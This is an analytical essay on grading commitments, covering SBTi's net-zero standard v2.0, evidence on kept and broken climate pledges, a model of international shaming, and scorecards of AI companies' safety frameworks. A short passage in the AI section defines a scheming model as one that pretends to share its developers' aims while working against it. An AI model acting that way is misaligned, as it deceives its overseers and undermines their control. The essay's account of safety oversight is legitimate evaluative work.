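Under version 1, SBTi approved targets but had no formal process for checking whether companies met them. The new assessment after five years partly addresses this. But ESG Today's *SBTi Releases Finalized New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reported that companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis and can remain in compliance even if they miss them. They must use the means available to them, disclose what held them back and explain how they are responding.

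SBTi argues that companies don't control their suppliers, power grids or the pace of new technology. If every missed target led to expulsion, companies would have a reason to avoid difficult targets or never join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified much the same problem in treaties, where high compliance can be a sign of shallow promises. But almost any company can find a barrier to blame. SBTi plans to set minimum progress requirements for companies that want to renew their targets, but left them for a later manual. That manual will largely determine how strict the "best-efforts" rule is.

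A company that misses its target has to cut emissions faster under its next one, but it never makes up for the extra emissions. Suppose a company emits 1 million tonnes in 2025 and plans to reach zero in 2050 by cutting 40,000 tonnes a year. Its target for 2030 is 800,000 tonnes, but it only gets down to 900,000. A new straight line to 2050 requires it to cut 45,000 tonnes a year, so its target for 2035 is 675,000 tonnes instead of the 600,000 in the original plan.

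### NewClimate Institute's verdict

Hans and Mooldijk (2026) reviewed version 2 of the standard for NewClimate Institute in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*. They call it a mature framework and welcome its focus on the near term, since version 1 put more weight on distant net zero targets. They also see several new requirements as improvements: boards must approve plans, companies that earn money from fossil fuels must commit to phasing out that revenue where relevant, and SBTi will follow up on results.

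Hans and Mooldijk's main complaint is that companies have too many options. Two similar companies could choose targets that nobody can compare, and both would get the same approval. They are especially doubtful about targets for the share of a company's suppliers or customers that set their own climate targets, since they know of little evidence that these work. They prefer targets for specific changes, such as a carmaker's share of electric vehicles, and hope SBTi will require these in its forthcoming sector standards.

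Two fashion companies illustrate the problem. SBTi approved both under version 1, and both companies' targets have its 1.5 °C label. H&M has promised to cut emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein has promised renewable energy only for its own operations, although its value chain produces 95% of its emissions. Shein's 2030 target would allow its emissions to more than double from 2021 levels.

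Under a contraction formula, a company that grows quickly before its base year can meet its target and still emit more than it did before it grew. If its emissions triple before the base year and it then cuts them by 25%, they end up at 2.25 times the original level. Version 2.0 doesn't remove this problem, because it uses the most recent year as the base year.

Hans (2026), in *Intent to integrity*, proposes an extra "gold standard" for companies that go well beyond the minimum. He has been a member of SBTi's expert group on scope 3 since 2025, so his criticism comes partly from inside the process. A second tier would give readers more information than a single pass mark. SBTi has taken a small step in this direction by offering optional recognition to companies that match their electricity use with clean power or pay for climate action elsewhere, but neither award measures how ambitious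 a company's main target is.

### Companies pay for their own validation

Companies pay SBTi to validate their targets. The charity that writes the standard also owns SBTi Services, the subsidiary that validates targets, so the group could lose customers if the standard became stricter. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers pay for the ratings.

Even if every reviewer follows the rules, the pressure could weaken the rules themselves, through easier options and more exceptions. In the foreword to version 2.0, SBTi's chair describes SBTi as becoming a "transition partner" for companies and wants their boards to see validation as "a strategic asset". An organisation can both help its clients and examine them, but the two jobs sometimes conflict.

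SBTi has some protection against this. Its criteria are public, so outsiders can check whether an approved target follows them. It revised the standard over two years with five expert groups and two public consultations, and a technical council approved the text before the trustees did. Fees also let SBTi serve 11,000 companies, which donors might not fund. But the safeguards don't remove the financial interest, and consultations can give companies another chance to ask for easier rules.

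Version 2.0 refers to "SBTi-recognized" validation bodies, so other organisations could validate targets. That would separate writing the rules from applying them, but if several validators competed for clients, companies could look for the most lenient one. The requirement for outside assurance has the same weakness, because each company chooses and pays the firm that checks its data.

### Carbon credits and renewable energy certificates

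The sharpest dispute about SBTi's independence concerned carbon credits, which SBTi had never let companies count towards their targets. In April 2024 its trustees announced plans to allow this for scope 3 emissions. Many of SBTi's own staff objected and called on them to withdraw the statement. The trustees then clarified that the standard had not changed and that any revision would go through the normal process.

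The dispute mattered because scope 3 often makes up most of a company's emissions. A company that had to cut 400,000 tonnes from its supply chain could have bought carbon credits at, say, $10 each and met its target for $4 million, without changing anything it bought or sold. Supporters of credits argued that companies have limited control over their suppliers, and that the money would pay for cheap cuts in poorer countries. Critics replied that many credits don't represent real cuts, and that even credits that do would remove the pressure to change supply chains.

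In version 2.0, credits still don't count towards targets. Companies can use them to earn separate recognition, at one of three levels, for addressing their "ongoing emissions". For a large company that emits 5 million tonnes over five years, the lowest level requires supporting 50,000 tonnes of cuts or removals elsewhere, or setting aside some money for climate action. The highest level requires covering all 5 million tonnes, with a budget of $80 a tonne, or $400 million. From 2035, larger companies will have to support carbon removals equal to at least 1% of their emissions.

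Renewable energy certificates have caused a similar but quieter argument. A certificate shows that someone generated an amount of renewable electricity, and its owner can claim to have used that electricity. Suppose a company uses 100 million kWh a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, so its electricity causes 40,000 tonnes of emissions. If the company buys enough certificates from an old hydroelectric dam to cover its use, it can report zero emissions from that electricity, even though the dam would have run anyway and the power stations supplying the company haven't changed. Under version 1, a company could meet its whole scope 2 target this way.

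SBTi has tightened the rules. The size of a scope 2 emissions target now depends on the average emissions of the local grid. Certificates must normally come from the same electricity region, and from generators that started operating or were rebuilt within the last 15 years. The age limit excludes the old dam but still allows a 14-year-old wind farm that has probably paid for itself. Companies can still use certificates to meet their targets, but they can claim only to have helped clean up the wider system, not to have reduced their own emissions.

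Certificates also don't have to match the hour in which a company uses electricity. A factory that runs at night can buy certificates from a solar farm. An earlier draft would have gradually required large users to match their consumption hour by hour, but the final version only requires them to report how much they match, and offers recognition to those that match at least 50%. Hans and Mooldijk consider this a missed opportunity because they think hourly matching would lead to more investment in clean power. SBTi has asked for more evidence before it decides whether to require hourly matching.

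### Do approved targets add up to the global budget?

Both formulas can keep emissions within a budget only if every company takes part, but SBTi validates only companies that volunteer. It also won't validate most companies that extract or produce fossil fuels until it has finished a method for them, and it doesn't plan to start defining the project to develop that method until 2027. If only the companies with approved targets follow their pathways, the world will exceed the budget.

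Adding companies' targets together would count some emissions more than once, because one company's scope 1 emissions are often another's scope 3. For example, a steelmaker, a carmaker and a delivery company may all count some of the same tonnes. Targets for the share of suppliers with climate targets also don't translate directly into tonnes.

The straight-line method in version 2.0 has another problem. In a draft of its methods, SBTi (2025) acknowledges that the line starts from whatever a company emits in its base year, and isn't designed to keep cumulative emissions within the budget or correct for past excess. On its original path from 1 million tonnes a year to zero, the company that missed its 2030 target would have emitted 12.5 million tonnes over 25 years. If it follows its new line perfectly after 2030, it will emit 13.75 million in total, or 10% more. Each further miss would add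 to the excess.

To fix this, SBTi considered a "budget-conserving" option in its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Target-Setting Methods Documentation* (2025), from the first round of consultation. The option subtracts a company's excess emissions from what it may still emit. By 2030 the company in the example would have used 4.75 million tonnes, leaving 7.75 million. To stay within that, it would have to cut its emissions by about 52,000 tonnes each year and reach zero in 2047, three years early.

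SBTi's *What's next for net-zero* says the second draft replaced this option with straight lines and sector pathways. The straight-line method lets any company set a target regardless of its past performance, whereas a strict budget could leave some companies that are far behind with targets they have no chance of meeting. But somebody has to make up for the extra emissions the straight-line method allows, and SBTi doesn't assign them to anyone. According to a footnote in version 2.0, alignment with a net zero pathway is not a "prediction, guarantee, or assurance" that one company's targets will be enough, on their own, to bring its sector or the whole economy to net zero.

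## Do graded climate pledges get kept, and does grading change behaviour?

Most companies that set climate targets for 2020 reported meeting them. But almost a third did not report an outcome, and those that missed their targets seem to have faced no consequences. It is harder to tell whether the targets changed what companies did, because many companies that set them were probably already cutting emissions.

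### The targets that fell due in 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320, or 31%, "disappeared", meaning that the researchers couldn't find an outcome from 2020 or later. The failure rate was 8% if all of these companies met their targets, and 39% if none did. Companies usually like to report good news, so the true rate is probably well above 8%.

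In 2017 Finnair promised to lower its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. By 2020 the target no longer appeared in the airline's financial statements, and Finnair had announced two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

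Few companies drew attention to their failures. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged in their reports that they hadn't fully met their target, and only 16 used words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and none of the targets that disappeared.

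Missed targets led to no significant change in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or companies' environmental scores. Yet the agencies that produce those scores for investors responded favourably to new targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without a detectable penalty for missing it. Lu and colleagues think the lack of consequences may be due to a lack of publicity. If so, their results don't show that investors would ignore a failure they knew about.

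The targets were due in 2020, when the pandemic reduced many companies' business and therefore their emissions, so some of the 633 probably met their targets by luck.

### Changing the target before it falls due

A company can also avoid missing a target by revising it before the deadline. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) collected targets from the public reports of 2,986 American companies from 2000 to 2024. About 1,000 had adopted emissions targets by 2024. Of the companies that had ever announced a target, 83% had revised one before its deadline. About 42% of the revisions weakened the target, 15% strengthened it, and the rest left its level unchanged.

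Some revisions are reasonable, since a company may learn that its original plan was impossible. But if a company promises a 30% cut, lowers the target to 15% and achieves 16%, anyone who reads only the latest target will count it as a success.

Missing a target doesn't stop a company from promising more. Xcel Energy, an American electric utility, missed targets for 2012 and 2017, then pledged in 2018 to cut emissions 80% by 2030.

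Researchers need old versions of pledges to catch any of this. They also need to keep track of companies that leave a scheme. A study of SBTi that followed only the companies that stayed would make SBTi members look more reliable than they were.

### Large cuts at eight companies

Members of corporate climate initiatives have cut their combined emissions a lot. Ruiz Manuel and Blok (2023), in *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress*, studied 102 of the largest members of SBTi and of RE100, whose members promise to use only renewable electricity. Between 2015 and 2019, these companies' total emissions from their own operations and purchased energy fell 35.6%, from 809 to 521 million tonnes.

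Eight electricity generators and heavy industrial companies made 86% of the cuts. The other 94 companies together cut only about 40 million tonnes, almost all of it by buying renewable electricity. In 2019, 71% of the renewable electricity that members bought came through contracts that were undisclosed or unlikely to lead to new wind or solar farms.

The eight large emitters' cuts were more substantial, but SBTi may not have caused them. By 2019, its members with targets for total emissions were 34 million tonnes ahead of schedule. But in 2015 their emissions had been 36 million tonnes above the combined baselines of their targets. Ruiz Manuel and Blok take this as a sign that the companies may have been continuing an earlier trend. They couldn't test this because they had no comparison group of companies outside the initiatives.

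### Companies that would have cut emissions anyway

Suppose ten companies have been cutting emissions by 5% a year because they are replacing old equipment, and ten others have flat emissions. The first ten join SBTi and keep cutting at the same rate. Four years later, the members' emissions are 19% lower and the non-members' are unchanged, even though joining had no effect on emissions.

Any voluntary scheme has a selection problem, because the companies that join may already differ from those that don't. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) found that companies were more likely to get SBTi's approval if they were larger, more profitable and had better environmental scores, and less likely if they had high emissions. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk) found that companies that make commitments go on to reduce their emissions, but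 also tend to have lower emissions in the first place. It found that commitments had only a small effect on the emissions of companies overall.

A better study pairs each member with a non-member that looked similar beforehand, then compares how their emissions changed. Sun and colleagues did this for 377 companies with approved targets. After approval, members' emissions were about 9% lower than if they had followed the matched companies' trend. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stricter matching left 172 members and gave almost the same estimate, which did pass the threshold. The study is better read as weak evidence of a modest effect than as proof of no effect.

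Most members had their targets approved in 2020 or 2021, and the data ended in 2021, so they had little time to act. Emissions were much lower by the fifth year after approval, but only six companies had been members for that long.

Other researchers disagree. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, report causal evidence that adopting science-based targets reduces emissions. SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cites several studies in which companies with approved targets cut emissions faster than their peers. It also reports that 86% of companies saw a positive effect on their pace of decarbonisation, but these companies paid for validation, so they are not the best judges of whether it worked.

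Net zero targets are harder to test because their deadlines are far away. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) matched companies that adopted such targets with similar ones that had not yet done so. The sample contained 906 companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors. Emissions tended to fall after adoption, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from no effect.

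Dietz and Hastreiter also checked whether the companies' management had changed. Companies without net zero targets were catching up on basic practices, such as giving a board member responsibility for climate policy. Companies with targets had pulled ahead on more demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios, but they often began improving the year before they announced the target. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a net zero target tends to formalise a change of strategy that has already begun.

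Matching can't solve the whole selection problem, because researchers can match companies only on what they can see. If a board privately decides to close a coal plant and then applies for a science-based target, the company will look just like its match until the plant closes. Researchers will then attribute the closure to the target.

Government policy can hide the effect of a voluntary target as well as create a false one. Aldy and colleagues describe two companies that are identical except that one pays a carbon tax and the other has a voluntary target that motivates it equally strongly. Suppose each would have emitted 100,000 tonnes without these incentives and now emits 80,000. A researcher who compares them and overlooks the tax will conclude that the target achieved nothing.

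### Governments have no control group

These methods don't work well for countries. Nearly every government has made a Paris pledge, so there are hardly any countries without one to compare them with. Pledges also change when governments do. Aldy and colleagues recount that the Clinton administration agreed to a 7% cut from 1990 levels and the Bush administration replaced it with a target for emissions intensity. Obama promised cuts from 2005 levels of 17% by 2020 and 26–28% by 2025. Biden promised 50–52% by 2030, and Trump dropped that goal.

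The United States met its 2020 target. According to rough figures from national emissions data, its emissions were about 12% below 2005 levels in 2019 and about 20% below in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. They were about a fifth below in 2025, so the country missed its next target by a wide margin. Someone who checked only the 2020 deadline would have concluded that the United States reliably keeps its pledges.

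If most countries keep their pledges, that could also be because they promised little, as Rogelj observed of those now on track to meet theirs.

A country's later emissions can't always show whether its rating was right. If a country meets a target that Climate Action Tracker rated "Insufficient", the rating may still be correct, because it measures ambition. The Tracker's projections of emissions under current policies are easier to test. A researcher could compare its 2021 projections for 2025 with what countries emitted, and separate the errors caused by later policy changes from other errors. The Tracker's estimate of global warming under current policies has barely changed, from 2.7 °C in 2021 to 2.6 °C in late 2025 and 2.7 °C again in November 2026. This is discouraging after five years of pledges and ratings, though warming might have been higher without them.

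It is hard to find good evidence that a rating led any government to strengthen its target. Most of the stronger targets the Tracker counted up to late 2024 had come by December 2021, soon after the treaty's first deadline for new pledges. Governments were also under pressure from each other and from voters at that time. The Tracker was grading governments throughout, so the treaty's calendar probably mattered more than the grades.

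SBTi has a more direct influence, since a company with a weak target has to strengthen it to get approval. A 2021 study by Freiberg and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues review, found that companies set harder targets and invested more in cutting carbon when they joined. But the companies that joined tended to have a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets, so this evidence has the selection problem too.

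### Criticism for weak pledges and for broken ones

Nobody can fine a government for missing its Paris target, so the treaty relies on embarrassment. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) cite a finding by the political scientists Tingley and Tomz that criticism from other countries increases support for climate commitments. But people's support for climate policies also depends heavily on what they expect the policies to cost, so a voter may agree in a survey that the country should keep its promise and still vote against a higher fuel tax.

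Critics who want larger emissions cuts need to criticise both weak pledges and broken ones. If they criticise only broken pledges, a cautious government can protect itself by promising less. A government criticised only for weak pledges can promise more and put off delivery, perhaps until after it has left office. A study of one kind of criticism doesn't show how well the other works.

Rankings apply similar pressure. International organisations such as the World Bank publish reports on governments' performance to expose laggards and draw attention to good practice, a strategy that Kelley and Simmons have studied. Melnick (2025) notes in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* that leaders may neglect other priorities to do well on whatever the report measures. None of this research shows that climate rankings have reduced emissions.

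### How shaming can lead opponents of climate action to pledge more

Melnick and Smith use a mathematical model to work out how shaming affects the pledges themselves. Two parties, Green and Brown, compete for power. Green finds it less costly to cut emissions and so wants larger cuts. The model has four steps:

1. The party in government makes a pledge on behalf of the country.
2. Voters work out what each party would do about the pledge, and elect one of them.
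3. The winner decides how much to cut emissions.
4. If the cut falls short of the pledge, other countries shame the government, which costs it a fixed amount.

In the simplest version, other countries can see exactly how much a government has cut emissions. A government with cost parameter λ gains *a* from cutting emissions by *a*, at a cost of λ*a*²/2, so its preferred cut is 1/λ. If being shamed lowers its payoff by σ, it will keep any pledge up to (1 + √(2λσ))/λ. Above that level, it will accept the shame and make only its preferred cut.

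For example, let λ be 1 for Green and 2 for Brown, let σ be 0.25 for both, and let one unit of *a* be a 20% cut. Green then prefers to cut emissions by 20% and will keep pledges of up to 34%. Brown prefers a 10% cut and will keep pledges of up to 20%.

| Country's pledge | Cut if Green wins | Cut if Brown wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 34% | 34% | 10% |
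| 40% | 20% | 10% |

A more ambitious pledge leads to larger cuts only up to a point. If Brown is in power, raising the pledge from 20% to 25% halves the actual cut.

If the parties care only about climate policy and the pledge won't affect the election, a Green government will pledge 20%, because then even Brown will carry out Green's preferred policy. If shaming were weaker, with σ at 0.09, Brown would keep pledges only up to 16%, so Green would pledge 16%.

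Now suppose that the parties care only about winning, and that the typical voter wants a cut of about 13%. A Brown government does best by pledging 34%. Voters know that Green would keep this pledge but Brown would cut only 10%. Because 10% is much closer to what the typical voter wants, Brown becomes more likely to win. If it does, it breaks its pledge and accepts the shame. A Green government in the same position would pledge only 20%, which both parties would keep, so that climate policy gave Brown no advantage.

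A rater that graded only the ambition of these pledges would therefore prefer Brown's, even though it was designed to fail.

Melnick and Smith introduce the model with a British example. In 2020, Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later, Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, delayed the phase-outs of new petrol cars and gas boilers, hoping to present his party as the cheaper choice. The delay doesn't show that Johnson made the pledge as a trap for Labour, and Labour won the 2024 election, mostly on other issues.

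The result also depends on the model's assumption that the shaming comes from other countries and that voters don't punish a party for breaking its word. If voters did, Brown's strategy would be riskier. The penalty from shaming is also the same for a near miss as for a complete failure. If it grew with the size of the shortfall, Brown would have more reason to make at least part of the promised cut.

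Melnick reaches an even gloomier conclusion with a related model, in which an international organisation publishes leaders' pledges. Some leaders share the public's wish for action, and others are beholden to special interests. If an ambitious pledge made voters think well of a leader, the second group would make one too, since announcing it requires no action. In equilibrium, both groups make ambitious pledges equally often. Voters therefore learn nothing from the pledges, and leaders put no more effort into cutting emissions than they would if nobody published them.

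Voters in this model observe leaders' policies directly and can still judge them on those, but real voters rarely know whether a country's policies are enough to meet its target. A rater that checks the policies and publishes the result gives voters information that a leader can't fake with an announcement, so grading policies may do more good than publicising pledges.

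## How are frontier AI commitments graded today?

Most of the scorecards that grade AI companies on safety come from university researchers and small non-profits. They measure different things, so Meta can score at least 60% on one and 5% on another without either scorecard being wrong.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published an early scorecard, a rapid review of companies' safety policies. The reviewers gave Amazon 58%, taking off marks because its policy didn't mention risk management or commit to outside audits. Later scorecards are more detailed and mostly harsher.

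### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

To grade companies against the text they signed, Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases word for word from the White House commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. For example, the commitment to research societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

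The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. But the companies had never promised to publish most of this information, because only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). Apple had joined only in July 2024, so it had five months to act before evidence collection ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

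Judging by these figures, all indicators seem to count equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for finding flaws have two, so reporting counts for 23% of the total and rewards for 7%. These weights reflect how many separate promises each passage contains, not how much each commitment matters for safety.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public, and others largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The average is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of how secure they are.

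Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did that they wouldn't have done without it. The report would be a direct, though self-interested, account of the commitment's depth, which none of the scores measures.

### What twelve safety frameworks contain

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported that its founder wanted to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. Those ratings drew on all of a company's public documents. A later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), graded only the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. This is fairer to small companies, which publish less, but it makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones.

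The benchmark is a set of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how the company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would trigger stronger safeguards
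- Risk treatment: the safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge them and what the public learns

Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a hedged one ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations, so anyone who disagrees can look up the passage.

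| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
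| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any group. None scored above 10% on identifying previously unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### The peer ceiling

The last column of the table shows the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision found at any company. Stelling and colleagues calculate it by combining the highest score on each criterion using the normal weights. Companies might reasonably complain that nobody could meet standards borrowed from nuclear power, but the peer ceiling is based only on provisions that companies already have.

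Here is a made-up example with three companies and three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names an executive responsible for risk | 50% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Describes how harm could happen | 30% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Commits to outside audits | 20% | 0% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted total | | 40.5% | 25% | 25.5% | 70.5% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. In an illustrative example, no company scores above 40.5%, but the peer ceiling is 70.5% because different companies do best on different criteria. In the actual study, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers. In analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, so a company that adopted the best existing provisions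 would still fall well short of the criteria.

A peer ceiling reflects what companies have been willing to put in writing, which may be much less than safety requires. It can also fall if a leading company removes a commitment. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, which no other company did, and the next best companies scored 25%. If Anthropic deleted that passage, the ceiling on this criterion would fall to 25%, and every other company would look closer to the best available practice without having improved.

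### Letter grades from seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than commitments. Its summer edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a 35-question survey that five of them completed.

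Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about, using a written scale for each domain. For current harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures and an F means widespread ones. The institute converts the grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F there, and none did better than a D+.

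The reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, so an expert could mark a company down heavily for one serious failing that a fixed formula might offset with many small successes. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If one reviewer gives a company a B and another gives it a D, readers see a C and can't tell that the experts disagreed.

The domains do have fixed weights, each a sixth of the overall grade, so safety frameworks, with four indicators, count as much as information sharing, with ten. Those ten include whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a policy proposal, even if it had kept all its own promises.

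Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow such changes, but it added two on current harms for this edition, including one on military use. The panel also gained a member.

### Two smaller scorecards

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original Seoul signers in February 2025. Six got an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade. Even the six signers that had fulfilled every part of the commitments got a B- or lower, so the grades evidently reflect the quality of the frameworks as well as compliance. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

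AI Lab Watch (2025) is mostly the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. He lists actions that he thinks companies should take against extreme risks and scores what they have done. Risk assessment has the largest weight, at 27%, followed by preparing for models that scheme, at 21%. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. In July 2025 he gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also lists companies' commitments, but this list does not affect the scores.

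In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman told another reader that the numbers convey real information and that he knew of no better substitute. He is probably right, but the first reader's question is a good one. A score of 100% from Wang and colleagues means that a company has published evidence on all 30 indicators, whereas 100% from AI Lab Watch would mean that it is doing everything on one expert's list.

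### One company on five scorecards

Meta's results show how little a percentage means without its scorecard:

| Scorecard | Meta's result | Meta's place | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | At least 60% | In the top 6 of 16 | OpenAI, 83% |
| The Midas Project | Missed part of the commitments | Not ranked | Anthropic, B- |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 4th of 7 | Anthropic, 27% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 21% | 4th of 12 | Anthropic, 34% |
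| Future of Life Institute | D+ | 4th of 9 | Anthropic, C+ |

Meta's rank varies much less than its score. It came fourth on three scorecards, though among different sets of companies. Meta scored highest when the benchmark was the broad White House text. It scored lowest on AI Lab Watch, where it earned nearly all its points for publishing and supporting safety research. It got 1% there for risk assessment, the category with the most weight.

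### Why the raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Raters can disagree because they cover different things (scope), judge the same thing differently (measurement), or think different things matter most (weighting).

Weighting can't explain the large gaps between companies. Google DeepMind outscored Meta in all seven AI Lab Watch categories, so it would have ranked higher with any weights. It also got the higher grade in all six of the institute's domains.

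In Stelling and colleagues' study, the weights affect whether Google DeepMind ranks ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, and Meta leads on the other three groups of criteria. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and each of the other groups for 20%, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. Meta's original lead was also too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on one of them would add about 0.4 points to its total, so grading Google DeepMind's framework slightly more generously on three criteria would have closed the gap.

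The ratings disagree mostly because they cover different things. Google DeepMind does more safety research than Meta, according to AI Lab Watch (56% to 28%), and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought its models were safer and its testing better. None of this counts in a study limited to the companies' frameworks. Meta did better there because it had described specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

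Differences in measurement are harder to isolate. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the smallest gap between the two companies in any domain. The two sets of judges reached different verdicts, but they also read different texts, because both companies had published new frameworks in April 2026.

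Companies revise their frameworks quickly enough to make any of these scores outdated. Stelling and colleagues finished grading version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework before Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Public evidence, taken at face value

All these raters depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so they will underrate a company with careful internal practices but a thin framework, and overrate one that ignores its detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. In its draft framework, xAI promised to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month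 after the model's release, no longer included them.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade spending on model weight security, because companies rarely disclose it.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a provision was present, not whether it was any good. A company can earn marks for capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it then hires lacks the expertise. The Net Zero Tracker's checklist has the same weakness.

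Some companies object that the benchmarks don't suit them. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and it told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline it accepted at Seoul.

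The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in its summer edition that voluntary self-governance is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. A company that follows the law but makes few public promises will do badly on a scorecard based on promises. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, but lets them decide how much allowance to make.

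### Who the raters are

SaferAI helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. SaferAI's researchers then ranked that framework third out of twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. They disclose this in the study, but it is still a conflict of interest, and another group should probably have scored G42. The high score needn't be a sign of favouritism, since people who know what SaferAI looks for will naturally write a framework that contains it. Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the median score of 18%.

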